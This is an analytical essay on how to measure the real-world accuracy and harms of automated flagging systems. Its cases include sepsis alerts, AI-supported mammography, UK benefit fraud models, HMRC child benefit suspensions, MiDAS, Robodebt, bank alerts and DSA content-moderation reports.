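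In the studies of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, the system was running for all patients at the hospitals involved. Researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was confirmed later or never received a response. Mortality was lower among patients with a quick confirmation, after adjustment for how ill they were. But the quick responses were not assigned at random. A doctor may respond faster when the symptoms are typical, or when the ward is quiet and every patient gets better care. Researchers cannot adjust for such differences if the record does not capture them.

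The TREWS comparison also concerns only the benefit of responding quickly to an alert, because there was no group of patients without the system. The October 2026 commentary calls the work a "prospective multisite trial", while the 2025 review correctly classes it as a cohort study. "Prospective" means only that the researchers planned the data collection before the events took place. Readers can check whether a study was randomised by looking for that word and for a description of who was assigned to what.

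### A randomised trial that counted missed cases

MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, also counted missed cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the software and the radiologists together, as a hospital would use them.

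The researchers looked for missed cancers by counting interval cancers over two years of follow-up. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next appointment is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Not all of these were mistakes, because some tumours grew after the scan. Random assignment should make such tumours about equally common in both groups, so the counts can still be compared.

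The university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was 12% lower with AI, but a difference between 82 and 93 could easily arise by chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, with a limit set beforehand at 20% more interval cancers. It met that goal, since the top of the confidence interval was 18%. The radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%, which matters in a country that is short of radiologists.

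Recall was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Based on these percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gain in recall therefore came from finding extra cancers at screening, and much less from a fall in the number that turned up later.

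Some of the other 65 or so were probably slow-growing tumours that were diagnosed earlier than they would have been at the next screening appointment. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Both kinds count as successes when recall is calculated. The next round of screening could help separate them. If it finds more cancers in the control group than in the AI group, the software had found those tumours early. If the gap between the groups never closes, many of the extra cancers would have been harmless.

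## Counting the cost to people wrongly flagged: benefit and payment fraud

A false sepsis alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the patient may never hear about it. A false fraud flag on a benefit claim mostly harms the claimant, who may have to find months of bank statements, live without the payment or repay money they never owed. Measuring this harm also requires counting how many people had to produce documents, how many lost a payment and for how long, how much debt the agency raised and later cancelled, and how many days passed between the flag and the correction.

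Much depends on whether the agency acts before or after it checks the flag. Britain has recent examples of both.

### The housing benefit model

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils run it for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In 2020, DWP began paying councils to review claims picked out by a statistical model. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, describes the model. It estimates how likely an award is to fall or end, and how large the change would be, from facts such as the claimant's age, gender, savings, tenancy and number of dependants. Each month DWP sent councils a score for every claim and marked the 400,000 highest in the country. When council staff reviewed a claim, they checked all of it against fresh evidence, and they could suspend and end it if the claimant did not respond.

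In a pilot, 64% of the claims that the model rated high-risk were incorrect. Once the model was in use, the share was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over those three years, councils investigated more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct, at a cost of about £4.4 million. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, objected in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that DWP had used the pilot's result to justify the national rollout.

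Benefit claims can be wrong without being fraudulent. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2023* estimates that 5.5% of Housing Benefit spending was overpaid that year. Fraud accounted for 3.5 percentage points, claimants' honest mistakes for 1.6 and officials' mistakes for 0.4, so more than a third of the overpaid money was due to mistakes. Even the fraud figure may include some honest mistakes, because a reviewer needs only to suspect fraudulent intent to classify an overpayment as fraud, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, also objects in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that DWP sometimes records a "claimant error" when people fail to declare another benefit, even though DWP's own records show that they receive it.

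The councils' counting rules probably made the model look better than it was, because they counted results that were not independent evidence that a flag was right. If a claimant did not respond to the review and the council ended the claim, the council could record a success. Some of those claimants had presumably moved away or knew they were no longer entitled, but others may have been ill or unable to understand the form. DWP also told councils to credit the review with any change they received during it, whatever the reason.

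Councils using the model saved £2.71 for every pound they spent on full reviews in 2021–22, but that figure leaves out claimants' time. The £4.4 million spent reviewing correct claims comes to about £22 per claimant. If answering a review also costs each claimant £22, or two hours at £11 an hour, the saving falls to about £1.36 for every pound of combined cost, so the reviews would still save more than they cost.

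### Why the hit rate fell

DWP told The Guardian that it could not comment because an election was under way, so the reasons have to be inferred. They do not include a large fall in the number of errors to find, which would have lowered precision even with an unchanged model. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the overpaid share of Housing Benefit spending at 5.9% in 2019–20 and 5.3% in 2021–22, a fall too small to have nearly halved the hit rate.

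Repeat reviews are a more plausible cause. The risk score did not account for recent checks, so a claim that council staff had just corrected could return to the top of the list the next month. DWP advised councils to skip these cases but expected a new review after a year. By then, the councils would have removed many long-standing errors. However, the hit rate had already fallen to 37% in the first year, before many claims could have been due for another review.

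The pandemic arrived between the 2019 pilot and the rollout. It changed people's incomes and made home visits difficult, and a postal form may uncover less than a visit. But the hit rate was no higher in 2022–23, when most restrictions had ended.

The change in scale fits the timing better, because it took effect at once and lasted. DWP funded councils for a set number of reviews and told them to move on to the next-highest scores if they ran out of marked cases, so the staffing budget determined the threshold. If the pilot took a smaller share of claims from the top of the ranking, its precision would have been higher for that reason alone.

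The model also had a weakness that scale may have exposed. It predicted that an award would fall or end, not that it was already wrong. People in supported accommodation, such as hostels, were two to three times as likely as others to have their claims end, and their awards were large, so the model gave them high risk scores. Many of them moved out. A tenant who leaves in March and reports it that month has made no error, but a model trained on endings will have given that tenant a high risk score in February.

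### What random checks would have found

Big Brother Watch compared the model's hit rate in use with its hit rate in the pilot, which tests DWP's forecast. To judge whether the model was useful, we need to compare its hit rate in use with the share of claims that would have been wrong if council staff had picked the same number at random.

Suppose officials review 10,000 flagged claims and find 3,500 wrong, a precision of 35%. The table shows how much the model contributed under three assumptions about the share of all claims that are wrong.

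| Share of all claims that are wrong | Found by 10,000 random reviews | Gain from the model | Random reviews needed to find 3,500 | Correct claims the model spares from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 7 times | 70,000 | 60,000 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1.4 times | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| 35% | 3,500 | none | 10,000 | 0 |

In all three rows, the model wrongly flags 6,500 people, and their experience is the same. At a base rate of 5%, finding as many errors by random selection would mean reviewing 66,500 people with correct claims, which is a strong argument for using the model. At 25%, it would mean reviewing 10,500, so the model spares only 4,000. A department might then reasonably prefer random checks, which are simpler and cannot single out a group.

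DWP already has the figure needed for the comparison, because a specialist team checks a random sample of claims every year to estimate fraud and error. One such sample contained about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of all claims for the benefits measured, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. For Housing Benefit, 15% of claims were overpaid and 9% underpaid in 2021–22, and 15% were overpaid and 8% underpaid in 2022–23. DWP's *Background information* warns against adding up the shares of claims with each kind of error, because one claim can contain more than one kind. The Housing Benefit figures can be added because they classify each claim by its final result, and they show that 24% of claims were wrong in the first year and 23% in the second.

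The model's 34% and 37% are 1.4 and 1.6 times those rates, so it found 10 to 14 more wrong claims per 100 reviews than random selection would have. If the councils' figures covered only overpayments, they should be compared with 15% instead, which raises the ratios to about 2.3 and 2.5. The lower ratios are more likely, because DWP gave councils a separate code for recording underpayments.

The comparison is rough. In 2022–23 the specialists took a fresh sample from only one of four groups of Housing Benefit claimants and reused older rates for the other three. They may also search harder than a busy council, which would make the model look worse than it was, while the councils' practice of counting non-responders as successes makes it look better. Still, the model seems to have been somewhat better than chance, but much worse than "64%" suggested.

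A targeted scheme can find errors less often than random selection. Targeted Case Review is a large DWP programme for checking Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In 2024–25 it found errors in 20% of the claims it reviewed, while the random sample found them in 24%. The department told the National Audit Office that the targeted reviews look for large errors, whereas the random sample counts any error above 10p. That could be true, and it is easy to check. If the targeted reviews are better at finding large errors, they should recover more money per review than the random ones, and DWP could publish both amounts.

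### DWP's case for machine learning

Since May 2022, DWP has also used machine learning to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people who cannot pay their bills while they wait for their first payment. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, calls the software a "supervised machine learning classifier", meaning that it learned from past cases whose outcomes officials had recorded. If a request scores above the threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request and made a decision.

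Unlike the housing benefit scheme, this one includes a random comparison. DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with the high-risk ones and does not tell caseworkers which are which. This makes caseworkers less tempted to trust the score, and it gives DWP a sample of low-scoring requests to check for missed fraud.

DWP defends the model in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random control group. DWP paid 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. It argues that demanding full evidence from every applicant would burden far more honest people than a targeted check does. A person always makes the final decision. When a caseworker approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day longer than for a request approved automatically and about the same as for other fraud checks. DWP concluded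 that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model and said it would retrain it.

This is a good defence of targeting in principle, but "three times" doesn't show how many honest people the model flags. The ratio is the same whether the model is right in 3% of cases and random selection in 1%, or the model in 60% and random selection in 20%. The median delay also doesn't show how much longer the slower half of approved applicants waited. The number who waited more than a week would be more informative, since an applicant may have no money for food.

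The model's direct savings are small. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through around 7,000 requests that staff rejected, or roughly £600 or £700 a request. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* could not establish whether the software had cost more than it saved, and DWP told the National Audit Office that it cannot separate the model's costs from its other spending on data analytics. The department says that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud indirectly, and that the model helped to more than halve fraud on advances. The model may have helped, but the estimates cannot separate its share from that of the other controls.

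DWP could also cheaply count how many of the 7,000 later received an advance, since refused applicants can ask again. Some would be fraudsters who had improved their story, but a high number would suggest that caseworkers had turned away people in need. The count would fit in the effectiveness assessment that DWP now sends to MPs, most recently with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

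### Stopping the payment first: child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but many do not tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC began matching its claimant records with Home Office travel data to find parents who seemed to have left and not returned. After a pilot, it began a much larger rollout in August 2025. The matching used no machine learning, and HMRC says staff made each decision to suspend a payment. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what followed.

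The travel data recorded bookings, so they did not show whether anyone had boarded the plane. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

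HMRC knew about these limitations. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked whether the claimant still appeared to be working in Britain, using records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax. HMRC had only temporary staff for the rollout and judged the check too difficult for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The matching also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Between August and October 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants at the same time as it sent them the first letter asking for evidence.

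| Outcome by April 2026 | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Payment restored after a PAYE check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

HMRC stopped the payments of 14,156 families who, as far as it could later establish, were entitled to them. Precision was 38%, and would be 41% if every open case proved ineligible.

The pilot's published success rate was 61%, but its denominator left out the people whom the PAYE check had already removed. Including them lowers the rate to 54%. Leaving the same group out of the rollout's figures raises its rate to 49%, so precision fell whichever way we count. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that a minister told Parliament the two stages were not comparable, because HMRC had later allowed people to confirm their eligibility by phone. The auditors agree that this probably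 made it easier to pass, so a few families counted as eligible may not have been. But HMRC also ended the payments of people who did not reply, and some families counted as ineligible may just have missed a letter.

The order in which enquiries closed also distorted the early figures. By the end of December, HMRC had finished 93% of the enquiries that would find the claimant eligible, but only 10% of those that would find the claimant ineligible. Precision calculated from finished enquiries at that point would have been about 6%. The number of people described as eligible also changed, from 14,994 at the end of November to about 13,700 in March and 14,156 in April, evidently because HMRC had reopened or reclassified some cases. A published count of confirmed outcomes should therefore carry a date and show how many cases remain open.

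### Measuring what the families went through

The review contains enough detail to extend the funnel past the flag, although with gaps.

| What happened to claimants | What the review recorded |
|---|---|
| HMRC demanded evidence | Up to 73 questions on 14 pages, and four kinds of document |
| HMRC stopped their payment | 23,794 claimants |
| They phoned for help | More than 22,500 calls by February 2026 |
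| HMRC settled the cases of those found eligible | 76% by mid-November, 93% by the end of December |
| HMRC paid compensation | £3,200 in total, to 51 people |

The documents included three months of bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. HMRC sent the longest form to everyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area, which it believes was most of the claimants. It had not tested the form on anyone.

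The most important missing number is how long the average family went without the money, which HMRC could not calculate. The closing dates give a minimum for the slowest cases. About 7% of the eligible families, or 1,000, were still waiting at the end of December, some two months after HMRC had stopped opening cases. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so eight weeks without payment leaves it about £360 short. HMRC repaid the money later, but families could not use it to buy food when it was due.

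The small amount of compensation is weak evidence that the harm was limited, though HMRC cited it as a sign of this. HMRC compensated 51 people, fewer than one in 250 of those whose payments it wrongly stopped. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, and people who had just answered 73 questions may not have wanted to start another claim.

The speed of the rollout made matters worse. It takes weeks for a claimant to receive a letter, gather the documents and get a decision, so HMRC had suspended thousands of payments before it knew how many of the first suspensions were mistakes. It recognised the problem around mid-October. In the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, it opened 9,839 enquiries, about 40% of the total. If it had opened 500 cases and waited for the results, it could have found the same fault while affecting a fiftieth as many families.

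### What confirming first would have cost

An agency that acts on a flag before confirming it saves the money it would otherwise pay to ineligible people during the check, but it also takes money from eligible people who were wrongly flagged. Whether to confirm first depends on how many people are in each group and how long the check takes.

Paying child benefit to the 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, and £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC puts the gross savings from this rollout at £60 million, so it could have given everybody a month to reply for 2% or 3% of the savings, and recovered part of that later. Families who replied in time with the right evidence would then have kept their payments throughout.

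Restoring the PAYE check alone would not have protected every eligible claimant. The check cleared 5,327 people, but another 8,829 were found eligible only after an enquiry, and they would still have lost their payments under the original process. When HMRC restarted the process in March 2026, it brought back the early check, shortened the forms and gave claimants a month to respond before any suspension. It also started with only 50 new cases a week. By early 2024, DWP had already stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by its fraud-detection software, after complaints from claimants and politicians.

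Stopping a payment before investigating is easier to justify when the money would otherwise be lost permanently. An advance paid to a criminal gang under a false name is very hard to recover, so pausing it for a day can make sense. Child benefit is paid in small regular amounts to people the state has usually known for years, so continuing to pay for a month while checking risks little money.

### Debts without a human check: MiDAS and Robodebt

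Two older systems did more damage, because they told people that they owed money. Neither relied on machine learning.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began assessing unemployment claims in 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' data and applied fixed rules to any discrepancy. Some rules spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked in January and lost the job in February seemed to have hidden earnings. The software sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could record the case as fraud without any official looking at it. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

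Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, clearing about 44,000 people, or 70%. Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, but the agency had not divided the cases at random, so staff involvement may not explain the difference. With 44% of those findings wrong, staff involvement was hardly a safeguard. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

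Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, matched benefit records with annual income from the tax office. It divided each person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight, and treated any excess over what they had reported as undeclared earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, would truthfully have reported no income while on benefits. The scheme would still have counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, and the government would have demanded repayment. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

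In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. A Royal Commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". An agency that treated repayment as proof of a correct flag would have counted hundreds of thousands of these debts as correct, although many people paid because they were frightened or had lost their payslips.

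| System | Method | What happened before confirmation | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit model | Statistical equations | Request for evidence | 34% to 37% of reviewed claims wrong |
| Universal Credit advances | Machine learning | Payment paused, usually briefly | About 7,000 requests rejected in three years |
| Child benefit | Data matching, staff decisions | Payment stopped | 38% ineligible |
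| MiDAS | Data matching and fixed rules | Fraud finding, penalty, money taken | 70% of fraud findings reversed |
| Robodebt | Data matching and averaging | Debt raised, often collected | Unlawful debts against 433,000 people |

The simplest methods in the table did the most harm. A rule that an official must confirm a flag before anyone loses money would have applied to both MiDAS and Robodebt, unlike a rule about what sort of software an agency may use.

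### Bank alerts with no known outcome

Banks also screen payments for fraud, and they can often check a flag within minutes. When the software blocks a card purchase, the bank texts the customer to ask whether they made it. The reply is independent evidence, and a false flag usually causes a short delay at the till.

Money laundering is different because the customer may be the suspect. Software flags unusual transactions, bank staff review the alerts, and the bank reports those it still finds suspicious to the authorities. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, published figures from 19 banks. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and sent about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Together, these rates suggest that roughly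 one alert in 600 led to an inquiry, which may not lead to a conviction. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10% of such reports in Europe led to further investigation.

The other reports were not necessarily wrong. Investigators can search them without telling the bank, and one may become useful years later. But nearly all the reports remain unresolved for the bank, so it cannot calculate its precision within any useful range. Banks tend instead to measure the share of alerts that become reports. This share measures how often their own staff agreed with the software, and a nervous compliance department can raise it by reporting more alerts.

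The customer knows even less, because American and British law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A bank may also freeze or close an account without giving the real reason, and customers cannot correct a suspicion they don't know about. The last two stages of the funnel are therefore almost empty, however many mistakes there are. Banks could still count, without naming anyone, how many accounts they froze or closed after an alert, how long the freezes lasted and how many accounts they later restored. Each year, the authorities could also trace what became of a random sample of reports and tell the banks how many had been of any use.

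## Reading removals, appeals and self-reported accuracy: content moderation

In the European Union, a social media platform that removes or hides a post or suspends an account must tell the user why. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to all platforms since February 2024, also requires platforms to send a copy of each explanation to a public database and publish regular summaries of their decisions. Few other operators of AI systems have to publish so much, but it is still hard to find out how many of the platforms' decisions were right.

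### Summaries and individual decisions

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes transparency reports, which give totals, and the DSA Transparency Database, which lists individual decisions. Providers of online services must publish a report at least once a year, and very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must do so every six months. Each database entry, called a statement of reasons, gives the type of content, the law or rule the platform applied, and whether software found the item or decided what to do with it.

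The database does not include the posts themselves, so a researcher can count how often Facebook acted against nudity but can't check whether any of the posts contained it.

In most cases, the platform also writes the rule that defines a correct decision, applies it and hears the first appeal. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms and conditions.

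### How the template works

Until 2025 each company chose its own format for the summaries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which platforms have had to use for all moderation since 1 July 2025. They published the first reports using the template in February 2026 and a second round in August. The numerical part is a machine-readable file that covers most of the later stages of a deployment funnel but hardly any of the early ones.

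| Stage | What the template contains |
|---|---|
| Processed | Monthly users, but not the number of posts |
| Flagged | Notices from the public and orders from authorities, but not software flags |
| Reviewed | Measures taken solely by automated means, and measures taken without them |
| Acted on | Removals, demotions, age limits, suspensions and other measures |
| Confirmed | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated tools |
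| Appealed | Complaints to the platform, and disputes before outside bodies |
| Corrected | Decisions reversed in full or in part, and the median time to a decision |

Some of the instructions are good practice for any funnel. For example, a platform must enter 0 if something could have happened but didn't, and leave the field blank if it could not have happened. A reader can then tell a platform that suspended no payments from one that makes no payments.

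Other instructions allow very different answers. When calculating the median time to act on a notice, a platform may leave out notices that it decided not to act on. One column is headed "measures taken after detection with solely automated means", but its instructions describe measures taken solely by automated means. A post that software found and a person removed would count under the heading but not under the instructions.

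The accuracy fields have the most serious gap. The template lists accuracy, precision and recall but gives no formula for any of them. It requires separate rows for each moderation system, with figures "for automatically removed content". Precision can be measured on removed content alone, but recall can't, because it also depends on the forbidden posts that the software failed to remove.

### Comparing the two records

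The template uses the same content categories as the database, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented this as a way to check one against the other. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) carried out that check in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms submitted between July and December 2025, and the platforms' summaries for the same months. They compared user numbers, promptness, automation, measures taken on the platform's own initiative and actions after notices, then scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5.

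The two records should agree on how often a platform enforced its own terms without a notice or an order.

| Platform | Measures in the database | Measures in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
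| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

The summaries contain about 794 million measures in total and the database about 625 million, so roughly a fifth are missing from it. Trujillo and colleagues compare the records by ratio, which makes YouTube's gap the largest, at about 176 to 1. TikTok's gap is much larger than YouTube's in number of decisions, at nearly 90 million.

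Late filing explains only part of TikTok's 35% gap. The median delay between a decision and its submission was 17.6 days, which would push about a tenth of a half-year's decisions into the next period, and late entries from June would partly replace them. For YouTube, a legal exemption may matter more, because platforms don't have to submit a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers much spam.

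The database and the platforms' summaries differ on how many actions followed notices of illegal content, and neither count is consistently higher. The database has 1,755,538 such actions for Snapchat, whose summary has 2,961, and none for X, whose summary has 388,095. Snapchat may have classified actions on ordinary user reports as responses to legal notices in the database and as own-initiative actions in its summary. That could account for about 1.75 million actions, but the two sources differ by 19 million on Snapchat's own-initiative actions.

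X submitted almost no entries to the database for the first 56 days of the period. Nearly all of its about 218,000 entries concern synthetic media, and X marked practically all of them as handled without automation on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They scored X's database entries 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, but gave its summary 4.67, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

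Matching totals can also hide disagreement. YouTube's two counts for advertisements differ by less than 2%, but the share of decisions attributed to automation is far higher in the summary than in the database. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their summaries but did not label a single database entry as fully automated. The two records therefore conflict on how often a person looked at a post before it was removed.

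Even user numbers, the template's only denominator, need checking. YouTube reports 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google says it may overcount because it has limited ability to track people across devices, but the figures cover signed-in users, who can be matched by account.

Before the first harmonised reports came out, Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025) warned that a rigid template might encourage "cosmetic compliance". X fit that description, with a well-formatted summary and nearly useless database entries. The common format still made mismatches between the two easy to find. Even if they had agreed, that would not have shown that the moderation decisions were right, since both come from the same company.

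### What the accuracy figures imply

Trujillo and colleagues also collected each platform's overall accuracy, precision and recall. These three figures are enough to calculate a fourth, the share of content that breaks the rules, provided that they all describe the same content. Call that share b. The software misses b × (1 − recall) of all content and wrongly flags b × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. These are all of its errors, so they add up to 1 − accuracy, which gives:

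b = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
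| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1.1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Facebook's software misses 48% of forbidden content, yet its accuracy rounds to 100% because so little content is forbidden. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many removals were wrong. If 4% of the 172 million measures Facebook took on its own initiative in the EU were wrong, it made about 6.9 million mistakes in six months. Not all of those measures were automated, so this only indicates the scale.

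It is implausible that 96% of all TikTok videos break the rules, so the company probably tested its software on content already picked out as suspicious. Removing everything in such a set would give an accuracy of 96%, higher than TikTok's 91.8%. The recall of 93.8% would then apply only to the selected videos and ignore any forbidden video that never aroused suspicion.

Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy cannot all come from the same set of content. If 1,000 items are forbidden, a recall of 0.95 means the software flags 950 and misses 50. A precision of 0.94 means it also flags about 61 permitted items. The total is 111 errors among at least 1,061 items, so the error rate cannot exceed about 10.5%, but Snapchat's reported accuracy implies 16%. The company may have averaged each measure separately over several systems, or calculated the measures from different samples.

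The platform with the highest score in this table is therefore not necessarily the best at moderation. Facebook's recall is 0.52 and TikTok's is 0.938, but Facebook may have chosen a harder test.

### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

YouTube's figures for user content look much stranger. If all three describe the same content, a million items break down as follows.

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed | Total |
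|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 10,798 | 989,183 | 999,981 |
| Total | 10,814 | 989,186 | 1,000,000 |

The software classifies 98.92% of the items correctly. Software that flagged nothing would also score 98.92%, because the number of correct classifications would differ by only about 14 per million items. Software can therefore be 98.9% accurate while finding only one in every 670 forbidden items.

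A rough check suggests that YouTube's recall of 0.0015 doesn't mean its software overlooks 99.85% of forbidden content. Trujillo and colleagues reproduce the three figures without the definitions behind them. YouTube's summary contains about 30 million own-initiative measures on user content. If software correctly took half of them, a recall of 0.0015 would imply 10 billion forbidden items. At a base rate of 1.1%, that would mean more than 900 billion items in total, or about five billion a day. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts uploads at over 500 hours of video a minute, so if the items were all videos, the average one would last about half a second. Comments may count as items too, but five billion a day is still hard to believe.

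A narrower definition could explain the figure. Google says its systems act on some videos automatically and send others to human reviewers. If YouTube counted only fully automatic removals as successes, every forbidden video that software sent to a reviewer would count as a miss. Or the test sample may have come from content that earlier filters had already let through, so most of what the software can catch was already gone. In either case, YouTube would find far more than 0.15% of forbidden content. If the accuracy figure came from the same sample, it would still be uninformative, because software that removed nothing would be just as accurate.

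The meaning of the three measures therefore depends on YouTube's own explanation, which the template requires in a column for contextual information. Anyone who quotes the 0.0015 or the 0.989 should include that explanation.

### What an overturn rate measures

Companies often cite appeals, which offer evidence that does not depend on the platform's choice of test set. According to Google's report for the first half of 2025, fewer than 0.05% of all automated moderation actions on Google Shopping were overturned, but 71% of the appeals Google closed in that period succeeded.

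Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. The first is the share of all the platform's actions that it later reversed, and the second is the share of appeals that succeeded. For Google Shopping, the number of appeals was less than 0.07% of the number of actions. Neither figure is the system's error rate, though the first makes the system look almost perfect and the second makes it look wrong more than half the time.

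To see why, let e be the true share of actions that are wrong, w the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and c the share of rightly treated users who appeal. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, then:

- O ÷ N = e × w
- O ÷ A = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × c)

The first equals the error rate only if every wrongly treated user appeals, and the second only if wrongly and rightly treated users appeal equally often. People who know they have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, which would push O ÷ A above the error rate. But a spammer who uses a script to appeal every removal would lower it.

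Two invented platforms show how far apart the truth can be when the published counts are the same.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 10,000 (50%) | 10,000 (5%) |
| Appeals against right removals | 10,000 (1.0%) | 10,000 (1.3%) |
| All appeals (A) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
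| Reversals (O) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| O ÷ N | 1% | 1% |
| O ÷ A | 50% | 50% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its users may not notice the removal message, or may not think a lost comment is worth filling out a form. Without the two middle rows, which no platform publishes, the counts are consistent with any error rate from 1% to 99%. The 980,000 removals that nobody appealed are unresolved in the same way as a gunshot alert that led police to an empty street, because neither outcome shows whether the system was right. Account bans at chatbot companies have the same problem.

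The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect, or about 50 million. This benefits those users, who had no legal right to challenge the decisions before. The 30% rate applies only to appealed decisions, so it does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. The eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study reported almost four times as many decisions in six months as users have appealed in total.

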